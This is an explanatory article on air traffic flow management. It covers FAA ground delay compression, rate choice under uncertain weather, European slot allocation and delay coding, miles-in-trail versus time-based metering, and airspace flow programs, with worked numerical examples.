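The FAA ran compression 1,385 times in 539 programs between January 1998 and July 1999, reducing planned delay by 12.7% on average. Among airports that used it at least ten times, the reduction ranged from 7.5% at Atlanta to 18.2% at Boston. The total saving was 3.17 million minutes, or nearly 5,900 minutes per program. By one estimate, airlines could have achieved about half of this by rearranging their own flights, as the old rules already allowed. The other half, worth about $40 million at $25 a minute, required exchanges between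 airlines.

United Airlines valued its savings much more highly. It estimated that it saved 11,000 minutes in the first month and a half, worth $3 million to $4 million, or roughly $270 to $360 a minute. These are the airline's own figures, but an airline that can move delay away from its most expensive flights may well save more than $25 a minute.

Compression reduced planned ground delay, but the researchers did not establish whether flights spent more time circling as a result. An index of how closely San Francisco's arrivals matched the planned flow rose only from 92.33% to 92.75% by March 1999, a change they considered probably not statistically significant. Kraus and Hubbard mention early reductions in delay of up to 48%.

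### Choosing a rate before the weather is known

In 1987, Amedeo Odoni of MIT first set out the mathematical problem of when to hold flights on the ground. In *Strategic Flow Management for Air Traffic Control*, Terrab and Odoni (1993) studied the basic case, in which flights from many places are bound for one congested airport. If the airport's capacity is known in advance, a standard algorithm finds the set of delays with the lowest total cost. In practice, managers have to choose delays while the forecast is still uncertain.

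Suppose 40 flights are due at an airport in a given hour. The airport can land 30 if low cloud persists and all 40 if it lifts.

| Program rate | If the cloud persists | If the cloud lifts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | no excess | 10 landings unused |
| 35 | 5 flights left circling | 5 landings unused |
| 40 | 10 flights left circling | no landings unused |

If leaving one flight to circle counts as much as wasting three landings, the rates of 30 and 40 are equally good when the chance of persistent cloud is 25%. The strict rate of 30 then has an expected loss of 7.5 wasted landings (0.75 × 10), and the loose rate of 40 has an equivalent loss (0.25 × 10 × 3). Above 25%, the strict rate is better. The compromise of 35 is never better than both in this example, because its expected loss is always halfway between theirs.

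A missed landing slot causes more total delay when many flights are waiting, because each of them lands one slot later. With slots two minutes apart and 60 flights still to land, one missed slot adds 120 minutes of total delay. Keeping a few aircraft waiting in the air can therefore be useful, since they can fill slots that would otherwise be lost. Quota Flow was designed to keep some aircraft waiting near the airport for this purpose.

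Demand is uncertain too. Ball and Vossen (2000), in *Quantifying and Reducing Demand Uncertainty in Ground Delay Programs*, list cancellations and late-filing flights among the causes. A cancellation leaves a slot open, and an unexpected flight can put two aircraft in the same slot. A program can therefore leave landing slots unused and make aircraft circle on the same afternoon, even if the weather forecast was perfect. Earlier reports of cancellations reduce both problems because managers can allow less for flights that won't arrive.

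Managers can also wait for a better forecast, but waiting reduces the number of flights they can still hold. If they act early and then cancel the program shortly before it starts, some flights have already waited unnecessarily. Ball and colleagues expected better data to make such late cancellations rarer during the trials. This happened at some airports but not others. St. Louis, where two airlines with very good data dominated the traffic, improved the most.

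Managers can reduce the harm from a wrong forecast by revising the program. Before the trials, they could make only crude changes, such as adding the same number of minutes to every flight. But frequent revisions make it harder for airlines to plan crews and connections. Liu and Hansen (2013), in *Ground Delay Program Decision-making using Multiple Criteria*, model the trade-offs between capacity use, predictability, efficiency and equity, and note that airlines may prefer different balances.

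### Is the division of delay fair?

Rationing by schedule treats a flight with 300 passengers like one with 30. A central planner might reduce the total cost of delays by holding the flights that are cheapest to delay. *The Multi-Airport Ground-Holding Problem in Air Traffic Control* (Vranas, Bertsimas and Odoni, 1994) extended this optimisation to a network of airports to include the delay a late aircraft passes on to its next flight.

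Ball, Hoffman and Vossen reply that the FAA has to treat flights equally and lacks the information to do otherwise. Even a passenger count would not be enough without details of connections, crews and each aircraft's next flight. The airlines have that information, so the FAA divides the slots among them and lets each airline decide which of its own flights should wait. This works well for an airline with many flights in the program, but an airline with only one has no other flight to swap it with.

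The 2002 paper also shows that rationing by schedule meets a definite standard of fairness. Rationing by schedule makes the longest delay as short as possible, then gives that delay to as few flights as possible, and continues in the same way through the shorter delays. In the worked example, one flight has to land at 17:50. K3 takes that slot and waits 25 minutes, which is less than any other flight would wait for it, because K3 has the latest scheduled time.

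Exemptions weaken this result. If 40 flights must share 600 minutes of delay, each waits 15 minutes on average, but if half of them are exempt, the other 20 wait an average of 30 minutes. An airline with mostly short flights to the airport then bears more delay than one whose flights come from far away. Ball and colleagues suggest comparing each airline's total delay instead of treating every flight separately, and adjusting the allocation to make up for the exemptions. Managers could also widen the program's scope, but more distant flights would then be held based on less reliable forecasts.

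Operators who file late have a stronger complaint. NBAA warns that their flights can receive excessive delays, because they are given the average delay before the software starts looking for a free slot. The rule discourages operators from filing late to avoid the queue, but it also penalises a business flight whose passengers decided to travel that morning. The researchers report a general consensus among airlines that owning slots according to the schedule is fair, but this is little evidence of what operators without a published schedule think.

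## Allocating departure slots in Europe and recording who caused the delay

European flow managers apply regulations to crowded sectors and airports, limiting the rate of entry by assigning take-off times. Regulations delayed flights by an average of 2.4 minutes each in 2025, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026), with 1.7 minutes due to en-route regulations and 0.7 to airport ones. The Network Manager records each delay against a place and a cause, and these records show which provider is accountable for it.

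### From a centre's request to a list of slots

When staff at the local flow management position find no alternative to a regulation, they agree with the Network Manager on the traffic to restrict, the period, the hourly rate and the reason, according to Pierre. They can change or cancel the regulation later. Managers can restrict only some of the sector's traffic, such as flights bound for one airport, or count a stream of flights without delaying it.

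As in an American ground delay program, the software turns the rate into a list of evenly spaced slots. Filing a flight plan counts as requesting a slot. Spain's air navigation provider, ENAIRE, requires airlines to file at least three hours before the aircraft leaves the gate (*Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, 2026). Filing later can lead to a disproportionate delay.

Flights receive slots in the order in which they plan to enter the restricted sector or airport. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 255/2010* (2010), the EU law on flow management, makes this the normal rule. It allows a different order only if the parties formally agree on it and the network benefits. Pierre also describes a priority score that decides between flights competing for the same slot and is intended to reduce total delay. The manual does not explain how the software calculates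 this score.

Each slot is provisional, and the software reorders the list as new flight plans arrive. Two hours before the flight is due to leave the gate, it sends the airline and the control tower a calculated take-off time (CTOT). After that, another flight cannot normally take the slot unless managers rework the whole regulation.

Flights already in the air, flights departing from outside the area the Network Manager covers, and flights with an official exemption are not given delays. A state that exempts more than 0.6% of its yearly departures must explain why to the Commission.

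### Five flights and a limit of 30 an hour

Suppose a regulation limits a sector to 30 entries an hour, or one every two minutes. Flights with earlier planned times have taken every slot up to 10:18, and five more flights are due to enter between 10:05 and 10:12.

| Flight | Requested take-off | Minutes to the sector | Planned entry | Slot | CTOT | ATFM delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
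| A | 09:25 | 40 | 10:05 | 10:20 | 09:40 | 15 |
| B | 09:46 | 20 | 10:06 | 10:22 | 10:02 | 16 |
| C | 08:38 | 90 | 10:08 | 10:24 | 08:54 | 16 |
| D | 09:34 | 35 | 10:09 | 10:26 | 09:51 | 17 |
| E | 09:07 | 65 | 10:12 | 10:28 | 09:23 | 16 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **80** |

Flight A has 40 minutes of flying time before its 10:20 slot, so its take-off time is 09:40. Its airline had asked for 09:25, so the ATFM delay is 15 minutes.

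At 06:35, another airline files a plan for flight F, which would enter the sector at 10:07. Its planned entry time puts it between B and C. But C has a long way to fly and, with a 10-minute taxi, is due to leave the gate at 08:28, so it received its take-off time at 06:28 and keeps the 10:24 slot. The other slots are still provisional, so F gets 10:26, D moves to 10:28 and E moves to 10:30.

F therefore waits 19 minutes, while C, which was due to enter a minute later, waits 16. Flights that start far from the sector get firm slots earliest, which protects them from flights that file later. The six flights wait 103 minutes in total, and the total would have been the same if F had taken C's slot.

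At this rate, the software would also set aside two of the 30 hourly slots for flights whose plans change after they receive a take-off time. Flights that file late cannot use these two slots, whereas the FAA's reserve slots are meant for such flights.

### Keeping, improving or losing a slot

Pierre's sample slot message is for a flight from London Heathrow to Malta. The flight is due to leave the gate at 09:50 and taxi for 20 minutes, so it could take off at 10:10. The message gives it a CTOT of 10:30, a delay of 20 minutes. A second message moves the CTOT to 10:20, which halves the delay.

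The software looks for such improvements every minute. A cancellation may free a slot, or the centre may raise the rate. Most flights get the new time automatically, but an airline can choose to receive a proposal instead, which it can refuse if, for example, passengers are still boarding. Staff in Brussels also intervene manually. According to EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report 2024* (2025), the operations centre's direct actions saved 2.8 million minutes of en-route delay that year, or 11.3%.

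An aircraft may take off from 5 minutes before its CTOT to 10 minutes after. ENAIRE reserves this window for controllers, who need it to sequence departures, and tells airlines to plan for the CTOT itself. If a flight will miss the window, the tower can request one extension of up to 10 minutes. The Network Manager refuses the request if the later time would overload any restricted sector on the route.

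Airlines can also swap the slots of two flights if both have received a take-off time and the same regulation is causing their delay. Each flight can normally be swapped up to three times. Two different airlines may swap slots if they have a formal agreement, although the Network Manager does not check that one exists.

When an airline's own problems make a flight late, the airline has to decide whether to report the delay. The FAA's rationing by schedule protects the flight's place in the queue because it uses the published timetable. The European list depends on the flight plan, so a flight can lose its slot when its departure time changes. Under ENAIRE's formula, the flight keeps its slot if the new gate time is earlier than the CTOT minus the taxi time and another 10 minutes. For a CTOT of 11:00 and a 15-minute taxi, the new gate time must be earlier than 10:35.

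In ENAIRE's example, an airline plans to leave the gate at 10:00 and could take off at 10:15, but the flight's slot is at 11:00, so its ATFM delay is 45 minutes. The airline then reports that the flight cannot leave the gate until 10:25. The aircraft still takes off at 11:00, but the ATFM delay falls to 20 minutes and the other 25 minutes are attributed to the airline. ENAIRE tells airlines not to postpone the gate time merely because they have received a late slot, since this would understate the ATFM delay and prevent the software from offering a take-off time earlier than the new gate time allows.

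### Flights that meet several regulations

A flight across Europe may pass through two or three restricted sectors. The software calculates the delay each regulation would cause, applies the longest, and fits the flight into the other regulations' lists at the resulting times.

Suppose flight D, now 19 minutes late because of the sector in the example, also has to cross a second restricted sector that would delay it by 40 minutes. It waits 40 minutes, and the whole delay is recorded against the second sector and none against the first. If the second sector's restriction were lifted, the flight would gain only 21 minutes, because the first sector would still delay it by 19. Delay records can therefore overstate how much time a single improvement would save.

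The first sector also has to accept D at 10:49, even if it has no free slot then. If many flights arrive this way, the sector can exceed its rate even though every flight obeys its CTOT. Managers can link the two regulations so that the assigned time fits both lists. Pierre's example is a restriction on departures from Germany between 06:00 and 09:00 that sends a cluster of flights into another restriction, on arrivals at Tenerife South, from 12:00 to 16:00.

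The software can also link one regulation to every other in the network, but this slows the system, and several such regulations compete with one another. Managers therefore use automatic linking only for cases such as strikes and closures.

### Choosing the cause

Every regulation has one of 14 reason codes, plus a letter for departure, en route or arrival. The Heathrow flight's message carries the letters CE, for air traffic control (ATC) capacity en route. These are the main codes:

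| Code | Reason | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| C | ATC capacity | Demand exceeds planned capacity, or complexity reduces it |
| S | ATC staffing | An unplanned shortage of controllers |
| T | ATC equipment | A fault in equipment such as radar or radio |
| I | ATC industrial action | A strike by air traffic control staff |
| W | Weather | Storms, fog, wind, snow and similar conditions |
| M | Airspace management | Small-scale military activity |
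| P | Special event | Large sports events, summits, major exercises or system changes |
| G | Aerodrome capacity | Too few aircraft stands, building work or too much demand at an airport |
| V | Environmental issues | Agreed limits on noise or runway use |
| O | Other | Exceptional cases that fit no other code |

The remaining four cover accidents, airport services such as fire cover, strikes by other workers, and rerouting schemes.

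The flow position makes the final decision on the delay code. The Network Manager offers "strong guidance", but the provider whose performance is at stake can overrule it. Pierre asks staff to describe the cause, not the effect, in the remark that accompanies the code. "Airport closed" is not acceptable because it doesn't explain why the airport closed.

Whether a delay caused by a controller shortage is recorded as capacity or staffing depends on when the shortage becomes known. Centres and the Network Manager settle the next day's sectors and capacities by 16:00 UTC. If a controller falls ill the next morning and the centre cannot open a planned sector, the delay counts as staffing. If the centre knew about the shortage the day before, it plans fewer sectors, and the same delay counts as capacity. "Planned sector configuration" is one of the standard remarks for the capacity code.

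The staffing code is therefore a poor measure of the delay caused by having too few controllers. In 2024, delay coded as ATC capacity made up 39.4% of en-route delay, the largest share. This includes delay at centres that were full with every planned sector open and at centres that had planned to open fewer sectors because they lacked staff.

Weather accounted for another 35.9%, but storms also cause some of the delay coded as capacity. Aircraft fly around a storm into neighbouring sectors that are already full. The centre under the storm reports weather, while its neighbour may have to report capacity even though its own controllers and equipment are working normally. Pierre provides a remark for traffic diverted by a neighbour's disruption, but the remark falls under the code "other", which staff should use only in exceptional cases.

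Providers have reason to care about how delay is recorded, because a reroute that reduces delay across the network can add delay to the record of the centre that takes the extra flights. EUROCONTROL reports that plans for rerouting traffic around storms had limited success in 2024, partly because some providers did not approve plans that might have worsened their own performance.

The Network Manager keeps only the last reason entered for a regulation. Suppose a centre starts a regulation at 06:00 because of a staff shortage, and thunderstorms arrive at 10:00. If the flow position then changes the code to weather, the delay from before the storms is also recorded as weather.

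### Choosing the place

Airports and en-route centres have separate delay totals, so the location attached to a regulation matters as much as its code. When an airport cannot accept more arrivals, the best way to protect it may be to limit entries to the airspace around it. If the delay were classified only by where that limit applies, it would count as en-route delay, even though the shortage of capacity is at the airport.

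To prevent this, the Network Manager marks certain blocks of airspace as protecting an airport, and the software counts delay from regulations on them as airport delay. The block must contain the airport, and the regulation must apply only to flights going there. A regulation on all traffic through the same airspace still counts as en route. Flow managers cannot change the marking when they create a regulation, so they have less freedom to choose the place than the code.

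### Correcting the record

Providers, airlines and others can challenge the record afterwards. According to EUROCONTROL's *Modification of the ATFM delay calculation (NM release 20.0)*, the adjustment process covers how the Network Manager measured a delay, how it classified the cause, and which provider it held responsible. They report problems to the national and European authorities, which use the delay figures to judge providers' performance. National supervisors approved the current version of the process in 2019, according to EUROCONTROL's *Post-Ops Performance Adjustment Process Status Report 2023* (2024), and the Network Manager reports on it every year.

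The method of calculating delay has also changed. A tower can report that a flight is ready, in the hope of an earlier slot. Providers noticed that these messages could artificially alter the calculated delay, and with it the total for the provider that had requested the regulation. The Network Manager corrected this on 4 April 2016, which lowered recorded delay overall. Part of any improvement between 2015 and 2017 may therefore come from the new calculation. EUROCONTROL's data files label each figure by version to show whether it includes the 2016 correction and any later adjustments.

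### How well regulations protect a sector

Entries can exceed the declared rate even when every flight takes off within its window. With 30 slots an hour, all 38 flights with slots from 09:50 to 11:04 could enter the sector between 10:00 and 11:00 if those with slots before 10:00 left 10 minutes late and those with slots from 11:00 left 5 minutes early. Over ten minutes the excess could be proportionally much larger, with 13 entries instead of 5. Bunching this extreme is very unlikely because early and late departures usually offset each other, but smaller bunches form easily.

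The law makes the departure tower responsible for keeping flights to their slots, and ENAIRE's rules deny start-up to a flight that cannot meet its slot time. Compliance is looser in practice, and an airport has to account for its performance in a report only if 80% or less of its regulated flights comply over a year.

A flight that leaves on time can still enter a sector that was not on its plan. An aircraft that stays at 34,000 feet instead of climbing to 36,000 as planned may add to the traffic in the lower sector and leave its slot in the upper one unused. According to CANSO, flights deviated from their planned levels close to 600,000 times in the summer of 2024, and some of these deviations were unavoidable. The figure shows how often traffic differs from the plan on which the slots depend, but not how often sectors were overloaded, since many of the flights will have entered airspace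 with room to spare.

Pierre gives no figure for how often entries exceed the rate, and slot compliance is not a substitute for it. A sector can exceed its rate even when every flight takes off within its window, and several late flights do not necessarily push a sector over its rate.

Flow managers can limit the excess in several ways. They can delete unused slots in a period when flights have already bunched together. They can also adjust the window width, a setting that affects how evenly the software spreads flights with short delays. A smaller width smooths peaks in occupancy but delays more flights by a few minutes. Lowering the hourly rate would also protect the sector, but delays would be longer.

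Merging sectors needs a time margin as well. If three restricted sectors become one at 10:00, Pierre advises replacing their separate limits with the combined limit at 09:50. Otherwise the single team would take over all the flights that three teams had recently accepted. A large sector needs more than ten minutes, because aircraft take longer to leave it.

For a short peak, managers can delay particular flights instead of restricting everyone. EUROCONTROL's *Updates the ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025) sets out the rules that have governed these "cherry pick" regulations since 4 November 2025. The flow position looks for the flights that make the traffic complex and can delay each by up to 20 minutes. The flights must be due in the sector within two hours, and the flow position must choose them at least 30 minutes before they leave the gate. If an airline has several flights in the peak,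 the flow position should consider letting the airline choose which one waits.

The Network Manager first checks that neighbouring sectors can take the moved flights, and refuses the request if they cannot. A cherry-pick regulation may need to delay only two or three aircraft where an ordinary one would delay dozens. But it does not limit the number of entries, so a flight whose plan is filed or changed after the selection can still enter the peak without delay.

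## Spacing aircraft in the air, by distance or by time

Assigned take-off times reduce the number of flights heading for a crowded place, but they don't produce an even stream, so controllers also space aircraft in flight. They can keep each aircraft a set distance behind the one ahead (miles-in-trail), or aim to have each aircraft cross a point at a set time (time-based metering).

### Miles-in-trail as a rate

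A miles-in-trail restriction applies to one stream, such as all flights to one airport over a certain point. It converts into an hourly rate:

aircraft per hour = ground speed in knots ÷ miles between aircraft

At 450 knots, a 20-mile restriction lets 22.5 aircraft an hour pass, or one every 2 minutes 40 seconds. A 30-mile restriction allows 15 an hour, while the 5-mile radar minimum allows 90.

The delay depends on how bunched the traffic is. NBAA gives the example of a 30-mile restriction on ten flights departing Washington's and Baltimore's airports in one hour along the same airway, and expects considerable delays. At 450 knots, the restriction allows 15 flights an hour, so none of the ten would have to wait if they were evenly spread. If all ten were ready at once, the last would wait 36 minutes.

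Miles-in-trail is one of the most common flow measures in the United States, according to Ostwald, Topiwala and DeArmon of MITRE in *The Miles-in-Trail Impact Assessment Capability*. Traffic managers use it mostly for arrivals, when bad weather or heavy demand leaves an airport short of capacity, but also to open gaps where streams merge. The MITRE team found that managers had to rely largely on experience to judge a proposed restriction.

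### Passing a restriction back

A controller can rarely create large gaps alone. Suppose five aircraft reach a sector 5 miles apart and have to leave it 20 miles apart. The second has to drop back 15 miles, a delay of 2 minutes at 450 knots. The fifth has to drop back 60 miles, a delay of 8 minutes, which is about as long as many aircraft spend in a sector. The receiving centre therefore asks its neighbours to deliver the traffic already spaced, and they may ask their own neighbours to do the same, which is called passing the restriction back.

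The required distance grows each time the restriction passes back through a merge. If a centre requires 10 miles between aircraft in one stream, and two neighbours feed it equally, each neighbour has to deliver aircraft 20 miles apart. If one of these neighbours merges two equal streams of its own, it needs 40 miles between aircraft on each. A rate of 45 aircraft an hour on the final stream therefore means 22.5 from each neighbour and 11.25 on each of the two streams further back. Eventually the restriction reaches airports, where towers hold departures until there is a gap.

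The restriction also has to start earlier the farther back it goes. For aircraft to be spaced by 15:00, it has to start at 14:20 at a boundary 300 miles upstream. Aircraft that cross the boundary before then arrive unspaced. *Development of Miles-in-Trail Passback Restrictions for Air Traffic Management*, by Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco, presents a NASA model that calculates the values for each boundary. According to a summary in the magazine Tech Briefs, the user enters the restriction, its start and end times, the boundaries, and the maximum delay allowed on the ground and in the air.

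Under the FAA's *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal*, the Command Center must generally approve measures between facilities, except restrictions of 10 miles or less. NBAA notes that a facility must justify any restriction it requests.

### Where distance spacing wastes capacity

Passing a restriction back divides capacity between streams before anyone knows exactly how much traffic each will carry. In the final stream of 45 flights an hour, each of the two neighbours is allotted 22.5. If one has 35 flights in the hour and the other has 10, only 32.5 get through. The busy neighbour has to delay 12.5 flights while the same number of places at the merge go unused. Managers can set a shorter distance for the busier stream, but then they have to predict the traffic mix and change the distances when it shifts.

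Differences in speed also waste space. Suppose an aircraft flying at 480 knots is 20 miles behind one at 420 knots. It gains a mile a minute, so after 15 minutes the gap is down to 5 miles and the controller has to slow or turn it. If the faster aircraft is in front, the gap grows to 35 miles in the same time, and the extra 15 miles go unused.

Even when aircraft fly at equal speeds, the same distance between them represents a different time interval at different points in the flight. Aircraft 15 miles apart at 450 knots are 2 minutes apart. If they stay 2 minutes apart while slowing to 150 knots for landing, they end up 5 miles apart. An airport that can take a landing every 2 minutes therefore needs a different distance between aircraft at each stage of the approach.

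Minutes-in-trail sets a time gap between aircraft instead of a distance. NBAA describes it as a variation used mainly outside radar coverage. A 4-minute gap gives 15 aircraft an hour, whatever their speed. Each stream still has a fixed share of the capacity, even when another stream needs it more.

### Time-based metering

Metering software treats the streams as one queue. It predicts when each aircraft would reach a meter fix, a point on the way to the airport, if nobody delayed it. It then puts the aircraft in sequence and gives each one a scheduled crossing time that leaves enough room behind the aircraft ahead. The gaps can vary, for example with aircraft size. If an aircraft would reach the fix at 10:06 but is scheduled to cross it at 10:12, controllers have to delay it by 6 minutes.

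Slowing down absorbs delay gradually. An aircraft that slows from 450 to 420 knots loses 2 minutes over 210 miles, so it would need 630 miles to lose all six minutes. To lose them within 210 miles, it would have to slow to about 370 knots, which may be too slow for an airliner at cruising height. The controller can also lengthen the route. Flying 30 degrees off course and then back at the same angle adds about 15 miles to a 100-mile leg, or another 2 minutes. For a larger delay, the aircraft may have to circle.

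Centres along the route can therefore share the delay. In this example, three centres might each absorb 2 minutes if the first knows about the queue while the aircraft is still hundreds of miles away. The software can suggest speeds to help controllers meet the scheduled times. FAA's *Section 25. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM)* makes the facility managing the metering responsible for choosing the settings and for agreeing with the Command Center and other affected facilities when to start and stop it.

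Flights from nearby airports have to join the same queue. Under FAA's *Section 1. General*, a tower with the right equipment gets a release time from the metering system. The aircraft normally has to be airborne between 2 minutes before that time and 1 minute after. This 3-minute window is much narrower than the 10-minute window in a ground delay program, but an aircraft at cruising speed covers 22.5 miles in 3 minutes, so controllers may still have to correct the spacing in the air.

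### One merge under both methods

Suppose a north and a south stream meet at a point that can take one aircraft every 2 minutes, which is a spacing of 15 miles at 450 knots. With miles-in-trail, the upstream controllers space the aircraft in each stream 30 miles (4 minutes) apart, and the controller at the merge fits the two streams together. With metering, the software assigns times to the aircraft in both streams in order of predicted arrival.

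| Flight | Due at the merge | Crossing with miles-in-trail | Delay (minutes) | Crossing with metering | Delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 0 | 10:00 | 0 |
| North 2 | 10:02 | 10:04 | 2 | 10:02 | 0 |
| North 3 | 10:04 | 10:08 | 4 | 10:04 | 0 |
| South 1 | 10:05 | 10:06 | 1 | 10:06 | 1 |
| North 4 | 10:06 | 10:12 | 6 | 10:08 | 2 |
| South 2 | 10:12 | 10:14 | 2 | 10:12 | 0 |
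| **Total** | | | **15** | | **3** |

Most of the extra delay falls on the north stream, which has to leave room for southern flights that don't exist. At 10:02, for example, North 2 could cross safely but has to wait. South 2 also waits, because North 4 now crosses when South 2 was due.

The gain from metering depends on how uneven the traffic is. If northern flights arrived at 10:00, 10:04 and 10:08 and southern ones at 10:02, 10:06 and 10:10, neither method would cause any delay.

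### From the Traffic Management Advisor to Time Based Flow Management

NASA developed the FAA's first metering tool, the Traffic Management Advisor. The FAA began moving from spacing aircraft by distance to spacing them by time in 1996, and by 2008 it had installed the tool at all 20 en-route centres in the continental United States. The tool was meant for traffic into crowded airports, and centres could choose whether to use it.

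Between 2010 and 2013, the FAA upgraded the tool to Time Based Flow Management (TBFM). Lockheed Martin produced the new system under a ten-year, $202 million contract, according to Aviation Today's *FAA Deploys Next Generation Time Based Air Traffic System* (2013). The FAA also installed parts of it at 30 approach control facilities, which handle traffic near airports, and 37 towers. By 2015 the agency had spent more than $675 million over more than 15 years on testing and deploying time-based tools, according to *FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

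There is little evidence of what the spending achieved. Aviation Today reported that the FAA predicted a 2% cut in airborne delay, or about 7 seconds for a flight that would otherwise be delayed 6 minutes in the air. The auditors found that the FAA lacked adequate metrics for checking whether TBFM was producing benefits.

The audit's only benefit figure comes from Houston, where the FAA introduced smoother descents and adapted TBFM to support them. After the change, MITRE estimated that airlines would save $6.1 million a year in fuel, near the bottom of its earlier range of $5.8 million to $16.7 million. The savings came mainly from the new descents and only partly from metering. MITRE also found that TBFM might be causing additional delays, but it did not include their cost in the estimate.

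### Uneven use by controllers and facilities

The auditors visited seven en-route centres, seven approach control facilities and the Command Center between July 2014 and July 2015. They found that facilities used TBFM in different ways and to different extents. Three had the system running but had nobody assigned to manage it.

Many controllers did not trust the timer that shows how much delay an aircraft still has to absorb, because it fluctuated. Controllers who tried to follow it had to give pilots more instructions. In bad weather, facilities either switched the system off or ignored its times because they were inaccurate, so metering was least available when capacity was likely to be short.

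Controllers at six of the seven centres said TBFM increased their workload. One reason was that a controller might have to deliver aircraft to one facility by time and to another by distance. In two reports to the FAA's voluntary safety programme, controllers described switching from distance to time in heavy traffic as a distraction and reported a loss of the required separation between aircraft. The auditors counted at least 54 reports of problems with the metering tools in 2012 and 2013. Voluntary reports cannot show how common the problems were, and the auditors chose the facilities for their use of new procedures and features, not at random.

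Neighbouring centres also used incompatible settings. Oakland's centre could not rely on the Los Angeles, Salt Lake City or Seattle centres to help meter its arrivals, so it could not spread delay over a long distance, as metering is meant to do. Controllers at four of the seven approach facilities complained that centre controllers using TBFM left too little space between aircraft arriving on the new descents. The approach controllers then had to turn aircraft off the efficient routes that metering was supposed to protect.

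Much of this was a failure of training and management. The FAA tested and deployed the tools for more than 15 years without a national training programme for controllers, so facilities taught their own staff, mostly on the job. An internal FAA study identified 45 needed improvements in 2014. The agency postponed a national policy on using TBFM from June to December 2015, and Avionics Today's *FAA to Publish National TBFM Policy in December* (2015) also reported the December date. The FAA's standing orders now set out each facility's duties during metering, which formally addresses one of the auditors' complaints.

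### Deployment in 2026

TBFM is still in service at all the continental centres and at selected approach facilities and towers, according to FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. FAA's *NextGen Annual Report 2024* says it manages traffic "instead of using miles-in-trail" and has been adapted for most of the major airports the centres serve. But the agency's orders still contain rules for miles-in-trail, and facilities that have TBFM may not be using it.

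Metering close to the airport has been harder to introduce. The FAA never fully deployed a spacing tool that it introduced in 1999, and it abandoned another in 2013 after spending 11 years and $7.5 million on it. In 2015 it planned to start installing a third in 2019. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the FAA had pushed back its milestones for spacing and sequencing systems. An undated FAA presentation lists metering of arrivals farther out as available in at least one location, but metering near the airport as still in development.

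The FAA is replacing its flow management software with FMDS but plans to keep TBFM running for years. Ryan puts the contract for FMDS and SMART at $875 million over 12 years. The FAA's announcement of that contract does not mention TBFM.

The FAA has requested $24.6 million for TBFM for 2027, of which $23.6 million is for maintaining the existing system, including replacing equipment at the end of its life. The FAA's *NAS Enterprise Architecture Infrastructure Roadmaps v19.3* (2025) schedules this maintenance until 2031, with an enhancement in 2029 and 2030 and a redesign later. A wider modernisation of air traffic control includes new automation to track aircraft and optimise traffic, at an estimated cost of $10.2 billion. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), the FAA has no estimated date for starting or finishing that phase.

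### The case for distance

Miles-in-trail spacing does not require a forecast, because a controller can see on the radar display whether two aircraft are 20 miles apart. Spacing by time depends on predicting, for example, whether an aircraft will reach a point 200 miles away at 10:12. If a storm makes aircraft leave their planned routes, the predicted times may become useless, but controllers can still easily check the distance between two aircraft in a stream.

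The unused gaps add 12 minutes of delay in the example when the forecast is right, but they also absorb forecast errors. If North 2 reaches the merge at 10:03 instead of 10:02, controllers using metering have to move North 3, South 1 and North 4 back by a minute each. With miles-in-trail, North 2 would have waited until 10:04 anyway, so no other aircraft has to move.

Distance spacing also requires less of neighbouring facilities. A centre can ask its neighbours for 20 miles between aircraft even if they have different software settings or have switched metering off.

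## Steering traffic around a blocked area

A line of thunderstorms can stretch across sectors of several control centres. Pilots avoid the strongest cells, so traffic has to pass through the gaps, and every sector along the line can take fewer aircraft. Spacing the aircraft evenly does not help if more flights are due to cross than the gaps can hold. Each flight then has to wait on the ground, fly a longer way round or be cancelled. On 21 July 2024, when storms crossed Spain, France and the Alps, more than 500 scheduled flights in Europe did not operate, according to EUROCONTROL's *NM Weather Workshop 2025* (2025). Flow managers can best judge how many flights the gaps can take, but only the airline knows whether a particular flight would do better to wait or go round.

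### Airspace flow programs

American traffic managers mark the problem with a flow constrained area, which is a line or a block of airspace drawn on their display. Filters pick out the relevant flights, such as those crossing from west to east. Hanson and colleagues explain that managers can first draw a flow evaluation area, which only counts the traffic. A flow constrained area also requires airlines to act. Although the area itself may have plenty of room, its limit stands in for the limits of all the affected sectors and airports, because balancing each one separately would be nearly impossible. Control facilities have developed the usual limits over time.

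In an airspace flow program, managers set an hourly rate of flights for the area, and the software gives each flight due to cross it a departure time that keeps traffic within that rate. The FAA adapted the method from its ground delay programs, which assign slots to flights in scheduled order. It first used an airspace flow program on 5 June 2006, for flights into the north-eastern United States, according to the *Air Traffic Services Brief* of AOPA, the American private pilots' association. Managers had seven preset locations to choose from that summer and 18 the next, according to AIN's *Airspace Flow Program Will Expand This Summer* (2007).

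Before 2006, the FAA dealt with such storms by running ground delay programs at a few selected airports, according to Robinson, DeLaura and colleagues (2009) of Lincoln Laboratory. These programs held flights bound for those airports whether or not they would cross the storms. Suppose 80 flights an hour plan to cross a line of storms that has room for 50. Thirty of them are going to one large airport, which also receives 30 flights an hour from directions with clear skies. A ground delay program that halves arrivals at this airport holds 15 flights that would have crossed the storms and 15 that would not, so 65 flights an hour still plan to cross. An airspace flow program holds the necessary 30 from among the flights that plan to cross and does not delay those from clear directions.

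An airline can also take its flight out of the program by filing a route around the area. Managers find it harder to set the right rate than they do for an airport, because gaps in a storm can open or close within 15 to 30 minutes, while each rate applies to a whole hour.

### What the programs saved

The FAA used airspace flow programs on 43 days in 2006 and 2007 and calculated that they saved flight operators about $118 million, or $2.7 million a day. The figure comes from *Airspace Flow Programs (AFPs)*, a page by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. *Reducing Flight Delays Through Better Traffic Management*, written by the team that developed the programs, puts the combined benefit to operators and the public at almost $190 million, compared with less than $5 million for design and development. It projects a benefit of $2.8 billion over ten years.

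The team evaluated its own work, and the project was a finalist for an INFORMS prize. Any such estimate also depends on how much delay the old ground delay programs would have caused in the same storms. The benefit would still exceed the cost if it were only a tenth of the estimate. The ten-year projection is much weaker because it assumes wider use and new applications.

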